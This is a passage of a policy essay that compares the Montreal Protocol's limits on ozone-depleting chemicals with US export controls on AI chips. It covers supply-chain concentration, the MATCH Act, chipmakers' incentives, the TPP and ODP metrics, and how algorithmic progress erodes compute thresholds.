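Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, world production and consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen by about 60 per cent by 1993, four years after the treaty took effect, according to the OECD. The United States had pushed hardest for limits and also cut its own use most. Its consumption, weighted by ozone depletion potential, fell from 364,000 tons in 1986 to practically nothing in 1994. China's nearly doubled over the same period, from 46,600 tons to 90,900, which the treaty allowed because developing countries had later deadlines.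 The United States also wrote the AI chip rules, but in that case it plans most of the expansion.

### Could denial buy time or leverage?

Supporters of the controls can accept all this and still argue that denial makes AI safer. One argument is that a developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release for further testing without being overtaken by a rival, while one that is barely ahead can't. Finke's estimate, given earlier, puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. American laboratories could therefore, in principle, pause for up to seven months before Chinese ones caught up, and anything that widens the gap would allow a longer pause.

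Epoch AI's growth rate can be used to make a rough estimate of how long a chip control might delay a country. When supply doubles every nine months, a country that can get only half the chips it would otherwise have bought is about nine months behind where it would have been. A country that can get only a quarter is 18 months behind. This assumes that its supply keeps growing as fast as everyone else's, and a delay in computing power is not the same as a delay in what AI models can do. Chatham House argues that a gap in what models can do is getting harder to maintain, because developers now gain a lot from more efficient algorithms and model designs. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American competitors, even though the controls probably limited its computing power.

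The bigger difficulty is that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. Chatham House describes the controls as meant to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time to develop its own capabilities. None of BIS's official reasons for them involves slowing American development. A laboratory might still use some of its lead to improve safety, but the controls do not require this, and competition between American companies discourages it. An American company two years ahead of China could still be overtaken if it slowed down while another American company was two months behind.

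The other argument is that the controls give the United States leverage. If China wants advanced chips badly enough, the United States could offer them in return for a verified limit on the most dangerous kinds of AI development. That would turn the controls into something like Article 4, a penalty that ends when a country accepts the common rules. For the offer to work, the United States would have to accept the limit too, and China would have to believe that the restrictions would end and still need the chips. Denying China chips encourages it to build its own, so this leverage probably shrinks over time. Chatham House goes further and predicts that "any single point of control will be circumvented".

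Critics reply that denying rivals chips intensifies the race it is supposed to manage. A country cut off from chips has a strong reason to fund its own industry, whose output no foreign government can restrict. Its leaders may also come to see every American proposal for AI safety as another attempt to hold them back. American officials who defend the controls as a way to stay ahead will find it awkward to argue for slowing down. But China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, and free sales would have given its laboratories more computing power and made the race closer. It is hard to know whether free sales would have made the race any less hostile, because nobody can observe the years since 2022 without the controls.

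The race argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how the competition might end than as an explanation of how it began. The time and leverage arguments both depend on a pause or an agreement, which the controls alone do not provide.

### Proposals to bind every producer

Rivals have sometimes taken that step with weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements that could serve as models for AI. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) each cut their own long-range nuclear weapons and let the other side inspect them. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its 193 members to make or keep chemical weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, coordinates national policies on exporting arms and sensitive technology, which makes it the closest of the five to the chip controls.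 Mutual limits are not necessarily more durable, though. Russia suspended its part in the latest START treaty in 2023, and other Wassenaar members accuse it of blocking updates to that arrangement's control lists.

The most detailed proposal for chips is a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI. An international agency would monitor AI chip production, including high-bandwidth memory, the main processor, packaging and server assembly. Members could normally buy monitored chips, while non-members could not buy any. The notes to the draft present this access as a reason to join, so it closely resembles Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. If necessary, members could also stop non-members from renting chips in members' data centres.

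The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members would not have the same presumption of approval when buying the machines, because a country might join, build up an industry with the other members' help and then leave. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer.

Even so, the main version of the draft would let chip production continue without a cap, because chips have many valuable uses, and would restrict what members did with them. A ban on all new AI chips appears only as a fallback, in case monitoring and preventing smuggling prove unworkable. A ban would be closer to the CFC phase-out, but it would also stop the harmless uses.

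Other proposals would control the pace of AI development instead of the supply of chips. Finke's, for example, would cap the computing power used to train a model, for American and Chinese developers alike. Chatham House recommends a mixture of thresholds for the computing power used in training, limits on who may use the most capable models and for what, and checks on customers who rent computing power. Its plan is written for the United States and its partners, so it would restrain some of the countries that adopted it but still treat China mainly as an adversary to keep out.

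All of these remain proposals by researchers and campaigners, whereas denial controls have been in force since 2022 and have supporters in Congress. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places, was also moving through Congress.

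## Are chipmakers as few, and as willing, as the CFC producers were?

The ozone negotiators dealt with a small industry. In 1972 DuPont invited the world's fluorocarbon makers to discuss what happened to their products in the environment. Nineteen companies then paid for research together, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). The Stimson Center gives a similar count of about 15 CFC producers. DuPont was the largest, with roughly a quarter of world output.

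Advanced AI chips depend on even fewer companies, but these do different jobs in different countries.

| Stage | Leading company | Share | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC production, mid-1980s | DuPont (US) | About 25% of output | ICI and a dozen or more others |
| AI chip design, late 2025 | Nvidia (US) | About 65% of computing power shipped | Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei |
| Foundry work, all chips, third quarter of 2026 | TSMC (Taiwan) | 75% of revenue | Samsung, SMIC |
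| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly all, between the three | Few |

The figure for Nvidia's share comes from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which covers five large chip designers. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and Google shipped 976,000, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei each shipped less than a quarter of Google's total. These are estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same unit, gives most of its own figures a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

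Nvidia's lead is also the least secure of those in the table, because a rich enough customer can design its own chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 were about double the figure from three quarters earlier. At the end of 2025, Google held more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs itself.

The figure for TSMC, from Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*, covers both old and new kinds of chip. TSMC's share of the most advanced production is higher, since several of its rivals make only older kinds. But Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, known as 2-nanometre, to market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those chips were for laptops and phones, however, and Samsung still has trouble with its yield,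 the share of each disc's chips that work.

### Why the stages are hard to copy

Advanced chipmaking is far harder to start than CFC production was. A country that wanted its own CFCs could build a plant, and South Korea raised its output quickly around 1990.

EUV machines are the extreme case, because only ASML makes them. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes them as the most advanced chipmaking tool. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. ASML took about two decades to make the machines reliable enough for factories, and it depends on specialist suppliers that have few competitors.

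A foundry's main advantage is experience. Engineers raise the yield, the share of chips that work, by making chips, finding out what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps, so the company with the most orders learns fastest. Suppose two foundries each spend $20,000 on a disc with room for 60 large chips. At a yield of 80 per cent, a working chip costs about $417. At 40 per cent it costs about $833, and the second foundry will struggle to win the orders it needs to improve.

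Memory makers face a similar problem when they stack chips to make HBM, because one bad connection can ruin the whole stack. If a stack needs 12 bonding steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 89 per cent of stacks work. If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, only 54 per cent do.

Nvidia's advantage comes partly from software. Programmers have spent years writing AI code with Nvidia's tools, so a rival chip with the same rated speed is worth less to a customer who must rewrite that code to use it.

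### A chain of suppliers

CFC plants could replace one another, so if one country refused to cut production, its factories could keep supplying CFCs and perhaps expand. The treaty therefore needed nearly every producer to take part. In chipmaking, by contrast, each stage depends on the others, and the stage with the least capacity limits total output.

Suppose that in one year the world's foundries can make processors for 12 million AI chips, packaging plants can assemble 10 million, and memory makers can supply enough HBM for 8 million. Total output is then 8 million chips, limited by HBM. Cutting the HBM supply by a quarter would reduce output to 6 million, but cutting the processor supply by a quarter would not change it, because the foundries could still make enough for 9 million.

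Denial is easier when one country hosts the only maker of an essential machine, because its government can block a sale on its own, as the Dutch government can with EUV machines. When several countries have suppliers, as with DUV machines, they all have to refuse. A country under the controls has to master every stage of chipmaking that it can no longer buy from abroad.

The same concentration would make a worldwide production limit easier to run than the one on CFCs. But a cap on EUV machines would eventually slow the growth of advanced chip production everywhere, including in the United States, which is one reason no country in the supply chain has adopted one.

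But a monopoly on machines gives only slow control over chips, because machines that factories already own can work for many years with maintenance. And if an ally is reluctant, the United States can't rely on its own companies instead, because none of them makes lithography machines of this kind. It needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree, or has to pressure them.

### How the allies joined

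Having few producers helps a regulator only if their governments act, because the companies themselves want to sell. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 by not licensing their export. The United States was the first to restrict most other chipmaking tools, in October 2022, and then asked its allies to follow. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement in 2023, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026). Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did so for its more advanced DUV machines in September.

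The controls reached South Korea and Taiwan mostly through American law. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools made abroad and restricted exports of HBM. Two of the three big HBM makers are South Korean. The new tool rule exempted equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not equipment from South Korea or Taiwan. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own list of buyers to which exports require a licence.

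The CFC producers bargained over limits that their governments then wrote into national law. America's chipmaking allies have adopted only some of the American rules, and the biggest difference is in servicing. Chipmaking tools need constant adjustment and new parts, so their makers keep engineers at customers' factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from servicing equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may still do so, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

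Export controls also have a gap for older DUV lithography machines. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter controls, says Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of them and use them to make advanced chips through repeated exposures. CNAS agrees that allied companies can still sell Chinese buyers machines capable of producing AI chips.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. The bill would write the existing American controls on chipmaking tools into law. Government departments would then have 60 days to list the equipment and factories it covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching rules with the allies. If the talks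 failed, the United States would apply its own rules to the allies' companies through the foreign direct product rule. A company that kept servicing Chinese machines could face fines and lose access to American technology.

The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the annual defence bill before the end-of-year recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Reiners (2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*) thought it unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company, strengthened its supporters. Reiners adds that the White House could still choose how strictly to apply it.

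The bill's effect would depend largely on servicing. FDD Action thinks ending it could make the machines used for Huawei's chips obsolete within a few years, and ChinaTalk mentions experts who expect advanced tools to stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself is more cautious. Most of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's tools in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts are a harder problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The bill doesn't make clear whether those companies could keep supplying them, and a Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply them instead. China is close to the frontier in etching and deposition tools but well behind in lithography, so losing ASML's support would probably hurt most there.

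The Dutch government objects to the bill's method as well as its cost. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch plan to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask Washington not to enforce it (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, relaying Reuters in a Chinese state newspaper).

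A precedent from 1982 is discouraging. The Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe, but European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the allies have less reason to resist this time. The allies saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the sales of particular companies, and they have already accepted some American jurisdiction over smuggled tools. The distinction is fair, but ASML is Europe's leading technology company, and its sales matter a great deal to the Dutch government.

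### Why DuPont changed sides

CFC makers were unwilling at first. When the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, producers bought full-page newspaper advertisements to question the science. A trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont promised then to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health, but it didn't think such evidence existed.

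By the autumn of 1986, DuPont was willing to accept international limits on CFCs. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making them altogether, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica.

The scientific evidence had become much stronger, and so had the commercial case for a phase-out. CFCs were a cheap commodity, selling for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. In 1987 experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much to make, or very roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram. Customers would buy the replacements only if CFCs were phased out, and a phase-out would leave the market to the few companies able to make them. DuPont could also bear the risk, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

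CFC producers kept only part of their market. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting substances switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main chemical replacements. Most users changed to other technologies, cut leaks or did without. If 15 per cent of the old volume had moved to replacements at three to five times the price, revenue would have been 45 to 75 per cent of what CFCs had earned. This is a rough guide, because the estimate measures uses rather than tonnes, and nobody knew the outcome in 1987. But once governments had decided to end CFCs, a producer without replacements would have earned nothing from its CFC customers.

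DuPont stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by some opponents of regulation that the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell new patented chemicals. The producers also didn't all change their positions at the same time. ICI, which was further behind on substitutes, remained sceptical even after governments had signed the treaty.

### What Nvidia and the toolmakers stand to lose

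Nvidia can't follow DuPont's example, because the controls don't create a new product for it to sell to the customers it loses. The closest thing is a weaker chip that the US government will allow into China, and the government has changed its mind about those more than once. AI chips are also most of Nvidia's business, whereas CFCs were only 2 per cent of DuPont's. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, China and Hong Kong accounted for $17.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13 per cent.

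Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and that America is better off if Chinese developers rely on American technology. His argument carried weight in Washington, though Reiners probably overstates his influence in writing that he "almost single-handedly" persuaded President Trump and the cabinet to enforce the controls on Nvidia's chips loosely. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, also calls Nvidia and Huang key drivers of the case for selling to China. Nvidia had strongly opposed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

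Huang kept his access to the administration through a brief absence from his job in November 2026. Trump telephoned twice during the absence, and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Huang met much more hostility in Congress, where Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused him at a hearing on 3 December of raising profits by putting national security at risk. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, was hardly friendlier, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

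ASML has more to lose from the next round of controls. It expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, while JPMorgan estimates that the MATCH Act would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. JPMorgan's figure suggests that ASML would keep some Chinese business or find other buyers. According to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, but it also has good reason to know who its future competitors might be. Reiners reports that Dutch diplomats and members of the royal family have lobbied against the bill.

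American toolmakers' position is more like DuPont's. They already have to obey the stricter rules, so they would gain if their Dutch and Japanese competitors had to obey them too. After the 1978 aerosol ban, American CFC users and producers had a similar interest in a treaty. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts' office promises to "level the global playing field" for American technology. But equal treatment would only spread the loss of Chinese sales among more companies, whereas the CFC phase-out gave producers something else to sell.

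### Does it matter if they are sold out?

Supporters of the controls can answer that chipmakers lose little, because they already sell everything they can make. If Nvidia can get only 100 chips made and customers outside China want 130 at the current price, another 20 orders from China would make the queue longer without increasing sales.

There is good evidence of a shortage. Counterpoint Research found that demand for advanced chips and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, and expects factories to stay busy through 2027. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) also reports limited supply of the advanced processes that AI processors need. TSMC, which makes chips for nearly all the leading designers, can fill its best production lines without Chinese customers, so the controls cost it little for now.

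A shortage protects ASML less well, because its Chinese customers buy DUV machines, and the chipmakers waiting for EUV machines won't necessarily want DUV instead. ASML's third-quarter sales still reached a record €11.7 billion in 2026, and its net profit rose to €5 billion from €2.1 billion a year earlier. It could survive losing its Chinese sales, but nobody has offered to replace them.

Nvidia has reasons to fight for access to the Chinese market even when its chips are sold out. More buyers mean higher prices, the shortage may end, and Chinese developers who learn to use Huawei's chips may not switch back to Nvidia's. The shortage therefore reduces what chipmakers lose by complying with the controls, but it doesn't give them a reason to want the controls.

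That affects how hard a company is likely to look for cheating. Once DuPont was selling replacements, smuggled CFCs competed with its own products, so it had good reason to want the smugglers caught. When someone smuggles an Nvidia chip into China, Nvidia has already been paid for it. At the Senate hearing, Huang said that computers containing Nvidia chips were, "regretfully", reaching China through smugglers, but maintained that the company had obeyed the rules and was strengthening its safeguards. Carelessness could bring Nvidia penalties and further restrictions, but only if the government finds out.

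## How does each regime measure what it controls?

The Montreal Protocol and the US chip rules both reduce a technical judgement to a number. The treaty gives each chemical a weight, its ozone depletion potential (ODP), and limits the weighted total that a country makes and uses. The chip rules give each chip a score, its total processing performance (TPP), and require a licence when the score exceeds a threshold.

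### Weighing chemicals

Ozone depletion potential (ODP) compares how much ozone a kilogram of a substance destroys with how much a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys, so CFC-11 has an ODP of 1. The value depends mainly on how much chlorine or bromine the substance contains and how much of that reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, a refrigerant that replaced some CFCs, has a lower ODP than CFC-11 because it has one chlorine atom per molecule instead of three and most of it breaks down lower in the atmosphere. Halon-1301 has a higher ODP, even though it has only one bromine atom and no chlorine, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does.

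These are the treaty's values for six substances, from UNEP's *Annex A* and, for HCFC-22, UNEP's *Annex C*:

| Substance | Typical use | ODP |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Plastic foam | 1.0 |
| CFC-12 | Refrigeration | 1.0 |
| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | 0.8 |
| CFC-115 | Refrigerant blends | 0.6 |
| Halon-1301 | Fire extinguishers | 10.0 |
| HCFC-22 | Air conditioning | 0.055 |

The CFCs in the table belong to the same group, so they share one limit. Suppose a country uses 1,000 ODP-weighted tonnes of them and must halve that total:

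| Substance | Tonnes before | Weighted | Tonnes after | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| CFC-12 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| CFC-113 | 300 | 240 | 50 | 40 |
| CFC-115 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,000 | 550 | 500 |

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country can keep all its refrigerants and take the whole cut from foam and cleaning, where substitutes came sooner, or do the opposite. It can replace 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 125 tonnes of CFC-113, because both amounts count as 100 toward its limit on total ozone damage.

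That is true only if the weights are right, and some of them were wrong. *Annex A* describes its values as estimates to be revised periodically. An archived table from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Class I Ozone-depleting Substances*, compares them with scientific estimates from 2006, which put CFC-113 at 1.0. At that value, replacing 100 tonnes of CFC-11 with 125 tonnes of CFC-113 increases the damage by a quarter. The error for halon-1301 is larger. The factsheet *ODP values* (2016) lists later estimates of 12 to 16, compared with the treaty value of 10.

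Separate limits for each group kept the worst of these errors within that group. If halons and CFCs had shared one limit, a country could have given up 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and used 10 more tonnes of halon-1301. The treaty would have counted this as neutral because it gives halon-1301 an ODP of 10, but at an ODP of 15 the halon would have done 50% more damage than the CFC-11 it replaced. The weights mattered most while countries were still making cuts, and much less after the phase-out, since zero tonnes multiplied by any ODP is still zero.

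### Scoring chips

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits used to store each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives nearly the same result. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different bit length. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

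Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main thresholds, which use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A chip falls in the top tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Under the 2023 rule, a seller could send lower-tier chips to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object.

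In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a second pair of limits in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A chip on the control list with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still needs a licence for China, but BIS now reviews the application case by case. It presumes denial for chips at or above either limit.

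The table applies both sets of limits to five Nvidia chips. The figures are rounded, and the B200 is the version in Nvidia's GB200 servers.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2023 tier | Under both 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 5,000 | 6 | 2,000 | Top | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 4,000 | None | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 3,350 | Top | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 4,800 | Top | Yes |
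| B200 | 40,000 | 25 | 8,000 | Top | No |

### Designing to the limit

Nvidia made two of those chips, the A800 and H800, because of the rules. The original controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if the product of its speed and bit length was at least 4,800 and it exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. The A800, made for Chinese customers, had the same processor but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, and neither new chip needed a licence. A slower connection makes it harder to train a model across many chips, but programmers can recover much of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

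BIS concluded that chips not covered by its 2022 rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It therefore dropped the interconnect bandwidth test in its 2023 rule, which brought the A800 and H800 under control.

The density test was meant to close another loophole. With a TPP threshold alone, a designer could split an H100 into four pieces with a TPP of about 3,950 each, sell them without a licence and let the customer reconnect them. Each piece would still have the H100's density of 19.4, so the density test covers it. Pieces with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt, but a buyer would need at least ten of them to match one H100.

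Nvidia's response was the H20. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368, just under the lower tier's 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is under 3.2. The density test made this expensive. To stay off the list at that TPP, a chip has to be larger than 740 square millimetres, so the H20 uses as much silicon as an H100 for 15 per cent of the TPP. A buyer needs nearly seven of them to equal one H100 on paper. Gaming chips followed the same pattern. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, and the version it made for China came in at about 4,700. (The rule exempts chips not meant for data centres, but only below 4,800.)

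The H20 is slow at arithmetic but very fast at moving data. With the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, its memory speed allows 40 tokens a second, compared with about 33 for the H100. For a single user, the H20 therefore runs the model about a fifth faster, despite having a seventh of the H100's TPP. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because arithmetic becomes the limit.

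By then, running models had become a larger part of AI work, and TPP was the wrong measure for that work. BIS had already cited advanced models' need for memory capacity and bandwidth when it restricted HBM in December 2024. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speeds. The January 2026 rule set a published limit on memory bandwidth. The limit covers all of a chip's memory, inside or outside the package, so swapping HBM for another kind of memory does not exempt a chip.

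This time BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that could qualify. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives the MI325X a speed of 1,300 trillion operations a second, which makes its TPP 20,800 at 16 bits, 1 per cent below the limit.

The same rule makes it pointless to design a chip only for China. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau cannot exceed half the total TPP that American customers have received. A product that nobody in America buys therefore cannot be shipped to China or Macau at all.

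### Adding up harm, or checking one chip at a time

ODP weights let a government add up quantities of different ozone-depleting substances and limit the total. A TPP threshold determines which chips need a licence, regardless of how many a customer buys. An ozone treaty built this way would have banned large cylinders of CFC-12 but allowed any number of small ones. Before April 2025, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a single H100 but could buy 100,000 H20s, with the combined TPP of about 15,000 H100s, without one.

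A threshold is easier to apply than a cap on total quantity. An exporter can tell from a specification sheet whether a sale needs a licence. Enforcing a cap requires someone to keep a running total across every seller and reseller. The Montreal Protocol could require governments to do that because each had only a few factories and importers to track.

TPP is also a rate, whereas an ODP-weighted tonne is an amount. A tonne of CFC-12 can escape only once, but a chip keeps working for years, so the total amount of computing depends on how long owners run their chips and how many older chips are still in use. Even with a yearly limit on the TPP of new chips, the total TPP in use would grow until old chips wore out as fast as new ones arrived.

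Some newer American limits apply to the combined total of chips exported. One limits exports to half the amount sold to American customers, so the limit rises when those customers buy more. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have given many countries an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) each.

The November 2026 rule comes closest to setting a fixed ceiling on a total. It requires a licence for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries above 12 million TPP in aggregate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the target as significant volumes of computing power, enough to train or run advanced models.

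To turn this into chips, divide by the TPP of one. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's note on the earlier rule, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end processors, or 15,800 each, which is the H100's score. Then:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The same limit allows 300 B200s or about 5,070 H20s. Based on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom alone shipped about 2,600 times that limit in the third quarter of 2026.

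A cluster of 760 H100s isn't small, given what it can do. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, so the cluster could do the same training in about five months. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several governments have used to identify the most advanced models.

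The limit is still a threshold, but it applies to clusters instead of chips. A cluster can be a single data centre or several networked to work as one. No rule counts the total TPP that a company or country has, so a company that rented 11 million TPP from each of five unconnected centres would have 55 million in total and might stay below the limit at each.

### Does TPP track danger?

The Montreal Protocol's success depended partly on a common unit that tracked the harm reasonably well. For chips, total processing performance (TPP) works well as a common unit because any engineer can calculate it. The January 2026 rule also requires an independent laboratory to check the chips before they leave the United States.

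The measure used for chips tracks harm much less well than the Montreal Protocol's, partly because the harm depends on the user. A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys the same amount of ozone whoever releases it, but the same chip can be used to design a weapon or recommend videos, and most chips are used for ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. BIS partly accepts that harm depends on use, since its November rule exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social media companies.

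Adding up chips' TPP also treats them as perfectly connected, though they must constantly exchange results during training. Each processor in the system described on NVIDIA's *Grace Blackwell GB200* page exchanges data with the others at 1.8 terabytes a second, four and a half times as fast as an H800. A thousand such chips can do far more together than a thousand with slower connections and the same total TPP. BIS knows this but removed connection speed from its test in 2023 because designers had found it the easiest specification to cut. A fuller measure would describe chips better but give designers more thresholds to stay below.

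TPP also doesn't capture the gains from lower precision. Developers used to train mostly with 16-bit numbers, but have moved some of the work to 8 bits and now 4. A B200 performs about 2,500 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 10,000 trillion at 4 bits, but its TPP is 40,000 either way. A developer who can use shorter numbers without degrading the model gets up to four times as many useful operations from the same TPP.

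That is one example of algorithmic progress, which is probably the most serious weakness of any limit based on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

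C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computing power, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

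Estimates of the factor from single families of Meta's models range from 1, which means no progress, to 50, allowing for statistical error. At the central estimate, 760 H100s that need ten years to train a model today would need about 21 months with the methods of a year from now, and three and a half months with those of the year after. To keep the same capability out of reach, BIS would have to cut the November rule's limit from 12 million TPP to about 330,000, or 21 H100s, within two years. The limits on CFC-11 need no such adjustment, because it is as harmful per kilogram as it was in 1987.

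In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms. McCandlish thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. Since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, although it expects this to catch more of its own models than of its competitors'.

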